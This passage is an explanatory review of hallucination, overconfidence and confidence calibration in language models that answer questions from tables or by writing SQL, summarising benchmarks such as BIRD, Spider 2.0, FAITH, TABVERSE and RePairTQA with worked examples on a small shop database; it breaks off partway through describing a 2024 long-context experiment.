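# Hallucination and overconfidence in language models working with tables and SQL

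## Tables, SQL and the measurement of confidence

Large language models can answer questions about data in tables, such as last year's revenue or the number of patients on a ward. The answer is often a single figure, and a wrong figure looks just like a right one. Models sometimes produce answers that the data do not support, which researchers call hallucination. They also tend to report high confidence whether their answers are right or wrong, which is called overconfidence. Research on confidence and research on tables have developed largely separately. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) describes hundreds of papers on the confidence of language models, most of which deal with prose, and hundreds more on tables, which report how often models are right but not whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

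### Two routes from a question to a figure

In table question answering, a program writes the table out as text, such as Markdown, HTML, JSON or CSV, and puts it into the model's prompt with the question. The model then generates the answer directly, without running a query, so if the question calls for a sum, the model has to produce that sum as text. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides the questions into retrieval questions, which need only the right cells, and reasoning questions, which need a further step such as arithmetic. The survey finds no text format that works best across all models and datasets. Systems often cannot process a large table whole, so they have to select the relevant rows and columns first. If a model makes that selection, it can drop something the answer needs.

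In text-to-SQL, the model need not see the data at all. It receives the question and the schema, a description of the database that lists its tables, their columns and the keys that link them. From these it writes a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, and a database engine runs the query over all the rows. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, put the task formally: given a question $q$ and a schema $S$, the system outputs the query to which the model assigns the highest probability,

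$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S),$$

and the query is correct if its result matches the answer that the question implies.

When a model writes SQL, the database engine does the arithmetic, and it adds up a million rows as reliably as two. The risk lies instead in translating the question into SQL. A "name" in the question may match one column for actors and another for directors. The schema can also omit important details about the values. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a salary column stored as text with a currency sign, which a query has to strip before it can take an average.

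Real systems mix the routes. Some models receive a table in the prompt and then write Python or SQL to process it, and some agents run a query, inspect the result and revise the query before answering. For any of these systems, it is useful to know whether the model generated the final figure as text or the figure came from executed code.

A very small database is enough to show most of what can happen. It belongs to a shop and has two tables. The table `orders` has one row per order:

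| order_id | total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |

The table `order_items` has one row per item, so that order 1 appears twice:

| item_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |

Someone asks for total sales. The correct query is

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders;
```

and it returns 150. The table `order_items` plays no part in it.

### Errors, hallucinations, silent failures and overconfidence

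An error is any answer that differs from the correct one. For example, a model makes a plain error if it reads the `orders` table in its prompt and gives total sales as 100, when the table lists 100 as the total of order 1 alone.

A hallucination is output that the given table, schema or data does not support. For example, a model might write `SELECT SUM(discount) FROM orders;` when the `orders` table has no `discount` column. The database engine rejects the query with an error, so this hallucination is detected immediately.

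The word "hallucination" is used broadly and inconsistently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, complain that it groups together failures with different causes. They single out what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the same model answers the same question differently when only the random seed changes. A model that consistently repeats a mistake learned from its training data is a different case, even if a user sees the same symptom. A published hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

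A silent failure is a query or answer that runs or reads normally but is wrong. On the small database, a query that joins `orders` to `order_items` before summing returns 250, which is wrong because the join repeats the total of order 1 for each of its two items. Every table and column in that query exists, and no error message appears. The invented discount column is a hallucination but not a silent failure, because it causes an error. In table question answering, nothing is executed, so no error message can appear, and wrong answers are silent unless the model expresses doubt.

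The usual measure of overconfidence is the overconfidence gap, which is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy over many answers. Suppose the model answers twenty questions about the shop's two tables, gives a confidence of 90% for each answer and gets twelve right. Its accuracy is 60%, so its gap is 30 percentage points. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence would not prove overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten such answers wrong on average. Many errors don't imply overconfidence either, because a model that is right 60% of the time and gives its confidence as 60% has a gap of zero.

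### Execution accuracy and the benchmarks

Researchers measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. For table question answering, they compare the model's reply with the reference answer and usually allow some differences in wording, so "37 women competed" can count as a match for "37".

Comparing text works badly for SQL, because two queries can list the same conditions in a different order and mean the same thing. The standard measure is therefore execution accuracy. The evaluator runs the model's query and the reference query, which the benchmark's makers treat as the right answer, on the same database and compares what comes back. Li and colleagues write it as

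$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n),$$

where $V_n$ is the result of the $n$-th reference query, $\hat{V}_n$ is the result of the model's query, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise.

Two different queries can return the same result by luck, especially on a small database. If asked how many orders the shop has, a model might write `SELECT MAX(order_id) FROM orders;` and get 2, which is the correct count now but would be wrong if order 1 were deleted. Test-suite accuracy is a stricter measure that runs both queries on several databases with the same schema but different data, and counts the model's query as correct only if the results match on all of them. Both measures depend on correct reference queries, and Dave and colleagues cite expert audits that found annotation errors to be common in two leading benchmarks.

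Five benchmarks recur throughout this literature:

- WikiTableQuestions has 22,033 hand-written questions with answers, each about a table from Wikipedia.
- TableBench is a much harder set for table question answering, with numerical reasoning, fact checking and data analysis.
- Spider has 10,181 questions for text-to-SQL over 200 databases, each with several tables.
- BIRD pairs 12,751 questions with SQL queries over 95 larger and messier databases, 33.4 gigabytes in all.
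- Spider 2.0 has 632 tasks from business settings, over databases that often exceed 1,000 columns.

Scores on these benchmarks go out of date quickly. When Li and colleagues released BIRD in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached an execution accuracy of 54.89%, compared with 92.96% for people. By 2026 the best published test result was 81.67%. The change on Spider 2.0 has been larger. In *Spider 2.0*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that an agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the tasks, while the best conventional text-to-SQL system they tried solved 5.7% on a version that asks only for SQL. The top system on XLANG Lab's official leaderboard now scores 90.31 on Spider 2.0-Snow, a sister version with 547 tasks. Scores on different versions aren't directly comparable, but the 2024 figures no longer show what current systems can do.

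### Ways of getting a confidence score

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Stated confidence, or verbalized confidence, is the probability of being right that a model gives in words or numbers along with its answer. Voss, for example, asks for an answer and a score from 0 to 100% in the same reply. This takes one call to the model and works with any commercial service. But the model generates the number as text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it matches how often the model is right.

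P(True) measures a model's confidence in an answer after the model has produced it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method in a multiple-choice form. The prompt contains the question, the model's earlier answer, and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability that the model assigns to option (A) as the next piece of text. For the shop, the prompt would contain the question about total sales and the proposed answer 250, and a good score would be low because that answer is wrong.

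In their experiments, which covered trivia, arithmetic and programming, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped, though less so for long answers such as programs. Later studies use the name P(True) more loosely. Voss asks in a separate turn whether the answer is correct and takes the model's self-assessed probability, which is closer to stated confidence than the original method was.

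Token probabilities come from the machinery that generates the text. A model produces its output in tokens, pieces of a few letters each, and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. The probability of a whole output $s$ for a prompt $x$ is the product

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks as an output gets longer, so researchers often average the log probabilities instead. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it. A deeper problem is that the probability reflects uncertainty about wording as well as content. For example, "150" and "Total sales are 150" split the probability between them even though they give the same answer.

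In the SQL query `SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders`, the choice of `total` and `orders` is much better evidence of whether the query answers the question than the keywords and brackets are. Some confidence scores therefore count only the tokens that name tables, columns and constants, and others give extra weight to joins and conditions. All of these scores require token probabilities, which some commercial services do not expose.

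Self-consistency scores confidence using only the model's answers. The same model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and the score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If five runs on the shop's data return 150, 150, 150, 250 and 250, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. In text-to-SQL, it makes sense to compare the queries' results rather than their text, as execution accuracy does, because differently written queries can return the same result. Running the queries takes extra time and requires permission to run unchecked queries on the database.

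Semantic entropy also starts from repeated answers but looks at the whole spread. The method of Farquhar and colleagues sorts the answers into clusters that share a meaning, so that "150" and "one hundred and fifty" fall together, and then computes the entropy of the clusters:

$$H = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c).$$

$P(c)$ is the probability of cluster $c$, estimated from the token probabilities or simply from the share of answers in the cluster. High entropy means scattered answers. Voss converts the entropy $H$, in bits, into a confidence score of $1 - H/\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of answers. The five answers above, which split three to two, have an entropy of 0.97 and a score of 0.58. If the other two runs had instead returned 250 and 100, self-consistency would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.37 and the score would fall to 0.41.

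Methods that depend on repetition cannot detect an error that the model makes in every run. If a model always joins the two tables, it returns 250 each time, and both self-consistency and semantic entropy yield full confidence in a wrong figure. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, targets arbitrary errors and does not help with systematic ones.

### Calibration error and AUROC

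A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It can match the actual success rate, and it can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Agreement with the rate of success is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it attaches 80%, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists among 82 measures of calibration. To compute it, one sorts the answers into $B$ bins by their confidence, often ten bins, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

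$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ the total number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the accuracy in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ its average confidence. An ECE of 0 is perfect. ECE has no sign, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. A slight change in one score can move an answer into the next bin and shift the total, which is one reason some studies, including Voss's, also report a smoothed version.

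AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i\,\in\,R}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,W}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j]\Bigr),$$

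where $s_i$ is the score of right answer $i$ and $s_j$ that of wrong answer $j$. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a sense of scale, Farquhar and colleagues tested several scores on questions in ordinary language, without any tables, and averaged the AUROC over 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, P(True) 0.698 and an entropy computed directly from token probabilities 0.691.

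Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 95% confidence, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70, so the ECE is 0.25. The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. Every pair is a tie and counts as half, so the AUROC is 1,050 / 2,100 = 0.5.

If past results show that this model is right 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, replacing every 0.95 with 0.70 reduces the ECE on these answers to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.5, because all 2,100 pairs are still ties. A user then knows how accurate the model is overall, but still can't tell which 30 answers to distrust. Lane raises the same objection to ECE in general, since a classifier that gives every case the base rate gets a perfect ECE but is useless for telling cases apart.

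A second model also gets 70 out of 100 answers right. It gives 50 answers at 99% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 91%, of which 25 are right. Its average confidence is again 95% and its ECE again 0.25, but its AUROC is 0.74 because right answers more often have the higher score. A user who kept only the answers at 99% would have answers to half the questions, and 90% of those would be right. Rescaling helps here too. Mapping 99% to 90% and 91% to 50% brings the ECE to zero without changing the AUROC or the usefulness of the filter.

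Common recalibration methods, such as temperature scaling and Platt scaling, leave AUROC unchanged because it depends only on the order of the scores. These methods pass every score through the same rising curve, which changes the values but never puts a lower score above a higher one or separates equal scores.

Experiments support this. Kadavath and colleagues found that models they had trained further on human feedback looked badly calibrated. A single temperature setting, which flattens all the model's probabilities by the same rule, largely corrected this on three tests. Voss tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on answering questions from tables. Standard recalibration cut the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.315 to below 0.05, but the AUROC remained at 0.518, close to chance. The AUROC rose to 0.619 only when Voss added information about each case to the recalibration, such as the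 size of the table and the complexity of the question.

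## Errors in reading tables: financial reports and table formats

Companies state many of the figures in their annual reports twice, once in a table and once in a sentence about the table. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) blank out the figure in the sentence and ask models to restore it from the tables. They study intrinsic hallucination, which they define as output that contradicts or misrepresents the material in the prompt. But they score all wrong figures the same way, so an arithmetic error counts as much as an invented number.

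### Blanked-out figures in annual reports

The items come from management's discussion of the year's results in the 2024 filings of 453 S&P 500 companies. A program sets aside the tables and the sentence that introduces each one. It then searches the remaining text for numbers with a unit or scale, such as "$20.2 million", and blanks out one at a time. The model receives the sentence with the blank, the sentences on either side, the tables (19 on average) and a hint about whether the answer is an amount or a percentage. An answer counts as correct if it has the right unit and equals the original number at the same precision, so "$1.23 billion" matches "$1,230 million".

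Some blanks would be unfair test questions because the tables lack the information needed to fill them. Zhang, Fu and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each figure could be derived from the context, and kept only the 2,406 figures that all three accepted. They checked this method against finance experts on 1,124 figures from nine companies. All three models accepted 287 of these, but the experts judged 11 of them (3.8%) impossible to derive. If the main set contains a similar share of impossible items, they could account for much of the best model's 4.4% error rate. The filter can also make the test too easy, since it discards figures on which the three models disagree.

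The test has four levels of difficulty:

- Direct lookup: the answer is in a single cell.
- Comparative calculation: the answer compares one quantity across periods or categories, such as growth over the previous year.
- Bivariate calculation: the answer combines two quantities, such as a profit margin.
- Multivariate calculation: the answer needs three or more quantities or a chain of operations.

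Sixteen models were tested, and each wrote out its reasoning before answering. The table shows the error rates, in percent, of five of these models on the nine-company set, where experts assigned the levels. The last column shows their overall error rates on the main set.

| Model | Lookup (212 items) | Comparative (58) | Bivariate (22) | Multivariate (8) | Main set, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
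| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 18.2 | 62.5 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 25.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 27.3 | 62.5 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 19.3 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 62.5 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.0 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 100.0 | 63.0 |

Errors clearly become more common once a question needs a calculation, but this pattern is much weaker on the main set. Llama-3.3-70B got 65.3% of the lookups wrong but only 46.7% of the bivariate calculations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did slightly better on bivariate calculations than on lookups. The labels may be part of the reason, because models rather than experts assigned them on the main set. Each model classified its own reasoning, and an item's level is the most common label among the models that answered it correctly.

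The hardest level also has too few items to support firm conclusions, with eight in one set and ten in the other. *FinVerBench* (2026) misreads FAITH as evidence that top models fall from 95.6% on simple lookups to near 0% on multivariate calculations. The 95.6% is Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy over the whole main set, and the same model got eight of the ten hardest items right. The scores at or near zero belong to weaker models.

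Models often find the right number but give it the wrong magnitude, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these scale errors alone would raise Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Other mistakes come from ignoring a relevant cell. In one item, a property fund buys 90% of a venture, which then buys the shopping centre Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. The model has to fill in the price of the fund's stake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. But the venture has a mortgage, and a table lists an ownership share of 18.1% and a matching share of the debt, $7.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided $7.2 million by 18.1% to get a mortgage of just under $40 million, subtracted it from the price, and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million to get the correct answer, $20.2 million.

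### The same tables in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown

FAITH does not vary how the tables are written. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, hold the content fixed and change only its form. They took 700 questions about 629 tables from five existing datasets, including WikiTableQuestions, and wrote every table in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown. They also rendered an image from each version. Of the 17 models they tested, some accept only text and others accept both text and images. The score is the percentage of replies that exactly match the reference answer after light clean-up:

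| Model | HTML text | LaTeX text | Markdown text | Image from HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.4 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 51.1 | 48.4 | 46.6 | text only |

The choice of text format hardly matters for the two strongest models. Qwen3-30B loses 4.5 points between HTML and Markdown, mainly because the format changes how often it replies with only the answer. When Ahsan and colleagues also accepted longer replies that contained the right answer, the model scored 61.4% on HTML, 60.9% on LaTeX and 62.6% on Markdown. Gemma 3 27B scored about seven points lower on average with images than with text, while the InternVL3.5 models did about equally well with both. A model can have similar total scores in two formats and still answer individual questions differently, so disagreement between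 formats can serve as a warning sign.

Difficulty affects accuracy much more than format does. The strongest models that accept images often exceed 80 or 90% on the easy half of the questions but stay below 40% on the hard half. This gap is partly built in, because the difficulty labels are based on answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash themselves. Each answered every question from three images, and a question counts as hard if at most three of the six answers were right. Accuracy by question type is more informative. Models did best at judging whether a statement about the table is true, where a guess succeeds half the time, and worst at listing several items and at counting or arithmetic.

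Ahsan and colleagues also set bare structural tasks, which need no understanding of the subject. With tables as text, the two strongest models had these accuracies, in percent:

| Model and format | Count the rows | Count the columns | Give a value's position | Give the value at a position | Return a whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, HTML | 97.3 | 100.0 | 53.3 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2, LaTeX | 84.4 | 100.0 | 7.0 | 17.2 | 3.5 |
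| GPT-5.2, Markdown | 96.0 | 99.8 | 14.8 | 34.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HTML | 97.8 | 100.0 | 16.9 | 79.0 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, LaTeX | 89.8 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Markdown | 95.1 | 100.0 | 15.9 | 67.1 | 49.8 |

Models often count a table's header as row 0, whereas the reference answers number rows from the first row of data, which shifts every row by one. GPT-5.2's errors on LaTeX tables therefore don't show that it can't find a cell. The prompts for these lookups define the top-left cell as 0|0 without specifying that headers don't count. Results on images fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 gave a value's position correctly only about 3% of the time, but its score rises by 42 points if the row and the column each earn half the credit, as would happen if the column were usually right and the row wrong. The shift is rarer in HTML, perhaps because HTML has a special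 tag for header cells and basic LaTeX tables don't. Some answers also failed because the same value occurs twice in the table, or because the model added an extra separator to the row it returned.

### Why a grid is hard to read as a string

A language model processes a table in its prompt as a sequence. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) writes out the usual order, with the headers first and then the cells row by row:

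$$[H_1,\ldots,H_m,\;T_{1,1},\ldots,T_{1,m},\;T_{2,1},\ldots,T_{2,m},\;\ldots,\;T_{n,m}].$$

The shop's `orders` table becomes "order_id, total, 1, 100, 2, 50". If each cell took one token, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ of a table with $m$ columns would be at position $mi + j$, $mi$ places after its header. With ten columns, the cells in row 200 would be 2,000 places from the headers that give them their meaning, and vertical neighbours would be ten places apart. Real cells take varying numbers of tokens, so the actual spacing is irregular.

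**Finding the row and column.** To find a cell, a model has to match a row label and a column header, then combine them. It does this through attention, which lets it draw on some earlier tokens more than others. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) traced attention in 16 open models. The early layers scan the whole table, the middle layers focus on a few relevant cells, and the late layers amplify what those cells contribute. Blocking attention to the table in either the first or the second quarter of the layers cut accuracy by 44 to 65 points.

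They then examined 200 lookup questions in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The middle layers had missed the correct cell in 52.8% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen's. Even when those layers did attend to the correct cell, the final answer was right only 65.6% of the time for Llama and 71.2% for Qwen.

Models keep track of position to some extent. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports internal features that respond to the separators of a particular row or column in Markdown tables. But most language models process text from left to right, so if the question follows the table, they encode every cell before they reach the question. *From Table to Cell* (2026) compared such models with ones in which each token can also draw on later tokens. For a question about the number of plants in Algeria, the left-to-right model's attention spread over irrelevant rows,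 while the other model's attention focused on the relevant cells. The second kind was also less affected by reordering the rows. The two kinds also differ in training, so reading direction may not be the only cause.

To find the highest value in a column, a model has to check every row and apply any condition in the question. Ahsan and colleagues found that models often compared values within the wrong subset of rows. On lookups, a typical mistake was to return a plausible cell from the right column but the wrong row.

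**Aggregating.** A sum must include every value exactly once. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to calculate row by row in their written reasoning, so the reasoning grows with the table and small risks of error add up. If a model copied each value correctly with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it would copy 100 values without a mistake only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time. Wrong counts in TABVERSE are often off by one, because the model skipped a row or counted it twice. *TableRoute* (2026) finds that accuracy falls most on aggregation and computation as tables get longer.

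**Converting units.** A financial table usually gives its scale once, in a caption or header such as "in millions", and the cells contain bare numbers. A model that reads the right cell but misses the caption or header makes the scale error that FAITH often found.

**Handling missing values.** In CSV, an empty cell is two commas in a row, which is easy to overlook. The model also has to choose how to treat it. If the shop had a third order with no total, leaving that order out would give an average of 75, while treating the blank as zero would give 50. Sometimes the value is not in the table at all. *TOPBENCH* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asks for predictions, such as the likely insurance bill of a new customer, which a model has to estimate from past records. Models often treated these questions as lookups, even when they could run code.

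### Flawed data, with and without code

Most benchmarks use clean tables, but Gu and colleagues asked 12 data science experts for real tables and questions, and then damaged the tables in controlled ways. They deleted values, inserted obviously bad ones such as 9999, added outliers such as a resting heart rate of 220, mixed formats such as "22 lbs" and "22 pounds", or created contradictions such as a journey that ends before it starts. Each change affected at most 10% of the rows but made a straightforward calculation wrong. To answer correctly, a model had to recover the value from other cells or, if that was impossible, leave out the row. The prompt warned the models about all five kinds of flaw.

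The main comparison uses 53 questions and 313 versions of their tables, each with ten columns and about 8,000 tokens. Models either read the table directly or could also run Python on it. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model and method | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading | 17.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
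| GPT-4.1, code | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 71.7 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| o4-mini, reading | 83.0 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 73.6 | 32.1 |
| o4-mini, code | 100.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

On clean tables, using code removed nearly all of GPT-4.1's errors and all of o4-mini's. It helped far less with flawed tables. When values were missing, o4-mini was right about half the time with or without code. The models often applied a generic routine, such as dropping every row with a blank, without identifying the actual problem. When that is the wrong repair, the model gives a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

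Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, used the same material to find out whether models fail to notice the flaws or fail to deal with them. They tested three newer models, Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini, and found both problems. Whether the models noticed the flaws depended on the order of the rows, which had no bearing on the answer. When GPT-5 Mini read the table directly, it found all the relevant flawed rows in 43.9% of cases if they were near the top and 60.6% if they were near the bottom. The other two models showed the same pattern, and using code reduced the difference but did not remove it.

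Dealing with the flaws was the larger problem. On 154 questions, the researchers marked every relevant wrong cell and told the models to correct it where the table allowed and otherwise to leave out the row. Accuracy changed little. When given tables that were already repaired, models with code scored 39.0 to 59.1 points higher than on the marked tables. The models could therefore do the calculation, but they often failed to make the right repair even when the flaws were marked. Inspecting the table in several shuffled orders, combined with detailed guidance on repairs, raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models but required extra computation.

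More recent models detect flaws in tables well when asked about them. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in 1,000-row tables and gave six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a Python tool to find them. On questions about data quality, such as which label really means "missing", accuracy was 83.8% overall and at least 77.6% for every model. This task is easier than RADAR's, because the model can tell from the question that something is wrong and does not have to repair the table before answering a different question.

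The same six models correctly answered only 41.9% of questions about how one column affects another, such as the value at which an effect peaks. Python can compute these relationships, but the model has to choose which columns to examine and which analysis to run. When Jia and colleagues also supplied ready-made summaries and fitted effects, accuracy on these questions rose to 68.0%.

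## The same facts as a table and as prose

Models make more mistakes as tables get longer and as questions need more calculation. This could be because a grid is hard to read as a string, or because combining many values is hard in any form. To separate these explanations, several studies write the same facts as a table and as prose, then ask the same questions about each. Comparing a model's scores on separate table and text benchmarks isn't enough, because the questions also differ.

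### Moving columns into sentences

Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, built a benchmark called RePairTQA, in which every question comes with two versions of its tables. One version is the original. In the other, which they call semi-structured, a sentence in each row replaces some of the columns. GPT-4o first picks out columns that would read naturally in a sentence, such as names, prices and places, and leaves out technical ones such as identifiers. For a random combination of these columns, it then writes five sentence templates, which the researchers lightly correct. A program fills the templates with each row's values, puts the sentences in a new text column and deletes the original columns. The shop's `orders` table might become:

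| order_id | description |
|---|---|
| 1 | The total of this order is 100. |
| 2 | This order came to 50. |

A person can still add up the sales, but the query `SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders;` fails because the table no longer has a `total` column.

The 1,628 questions come from BIRD, MMQA and TableEval. MMQA's questions span several tables, and TableEval's real-world tables often have incomplete headers. The questions fall into seven groups by number of tables, table length, question type (lookup or multi-step) and schema quality. Short tables have fewer than 100 rows, and multi-step questions involve filtering, comparing or calculating. GPT-4o judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, and a human annotator agreed with its judgment in 96 of 100 sampled cases.

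Three models read the tables directly. Two other systems used text-to-SQL: a basic pipeline, in which a model sees the schema and a few example values and writes one query, and XiYan, which generates several queries and selects one. Their overall accuracy, in percent, was:

| System | Original table | Table with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading | 45.4 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading | 52.1 | 50.8 |
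| Qwen3-235B, reading | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Basic SQL pipeline | 69.1 | 38.7 |
| XiYan | 69.6 | 24.1 |

All three models that read the tables directly did slightly better with the original tables than with the prose, so the tabular form did not hurt their scores. Some of the differences could be due to chance. If the two scores came from independent samples of 1,628 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, which is larger than the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. A paired comparison of the answers to each question would be more sensitive, but the paper tests significance only for length, number of tables, question type and schema quality.

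The SQL systems lost 30 and 45 points because the conversion removed the columns their queries relied on. For example, both systems correctly listed the ten suppliers with the highest account balances from the original table, but returned wrong results or error messages once the balances were inside sentences.

The next table breaks the results down by group and adds Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers tested separately. Each cell gives accuracy with the original table, then with the same facts written as sentences.

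| Tables and questions | Number | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B | Basic SQL pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short table, lookup | 95 | 89.5 / 90.5 | 92.6 / 88.4 | 85.3 / 89.5 | 87.4 / 62.1 |
| One short table, incomplete schema, lookup | 169 | 71.6 / 63.3 | 81.1 / 73.4 | 66.9 / 57.4 | 24.3 / 16.0 |
| One short table, multi-step | 435 | 46.9 / 43.6 | 76.6 / 73.9 | 37.6 / 38.1 | 74.8 / 48.2 |
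| One long table, lookup | 78 | 53.8 / 48.7 | 60.8 / 59.5 | 45.6 / 44.3 | 64.1 / 51.3 |
| One long table, multi-step | 258 | 21.3 / 20.5 | 41.3 / 34.0 | 18.9 / 17.1 | 62.5 / 38.0 |
| Several short tables, multi-step | 427 | 53.4 / 50.8 | 82.4 / 78.5 | 41.5 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 34.0 |
| Several long tables, multi-step | 166 | 19.9 / 16.9 | 35.5 / 29.5 | 15.7 / 13.3 | 71.7 / 30.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the models reading directly, did better with the original tables than with sentences in all seven groups. Every model that read the tables directly lost the most from the switch to sentences when the schema was incomplete, between 6.5 and 9.5 points. This result does not fit Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani's own suggestion that sentences often help when the schema is poor because they contain clues about what the columns mean.

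The conversion picks columns at random, so it may miss the columns a question needs, which could hide a larger effect. The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on the short, multi-step questions. Accuracy was 46.5% when sentences replaced only the needed columns and 43.3% when they replaced only the others, so random selection does not seem to have hidden any harm from converting columns to sentences.

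The comparison has other limits. It sets the original table against another table with prose in some of its cells, not against free text. The models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, and it also wrote the templates and judged the answers.

### The cost of length and calculation

Table length and the need for calculation affected accuracy much more than presenting the facts as sentences did. On original tables with a clean schema, GPT-4o answered about 55% of questions correctly when the table was short and 28.9% when it was long, even though the mix of lookups and multi-step questions was similar. On lookups alone, its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 53.8%. On multi-step questions, GPT-4o got only 46.9% right even with short tables, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 5.4% right with long ones. One task was to find the id of the youngest user in a table with hundreds of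 rows. The models that read the table gave arbitrary large ids, while the SQL pipeline found the right one.

The size of the calculation effect depends partly on the prompt, which asked for only the answer. Unlike the models in FAITH, GPT-4o therefore could not write out its working. The comparison by length also uses different tables and questions, so something other than length may explain part of the drop.

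An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers varied length more directly and used no tables. Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani (2024), in *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs*, took five databases from Spider, turned their rows into sentences and wrote 90 questions of the kind that SQL answers. They then increased the length of the text from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The score is the average share of the expected result that appears in the model's answer, with half credit for partly correct rows.

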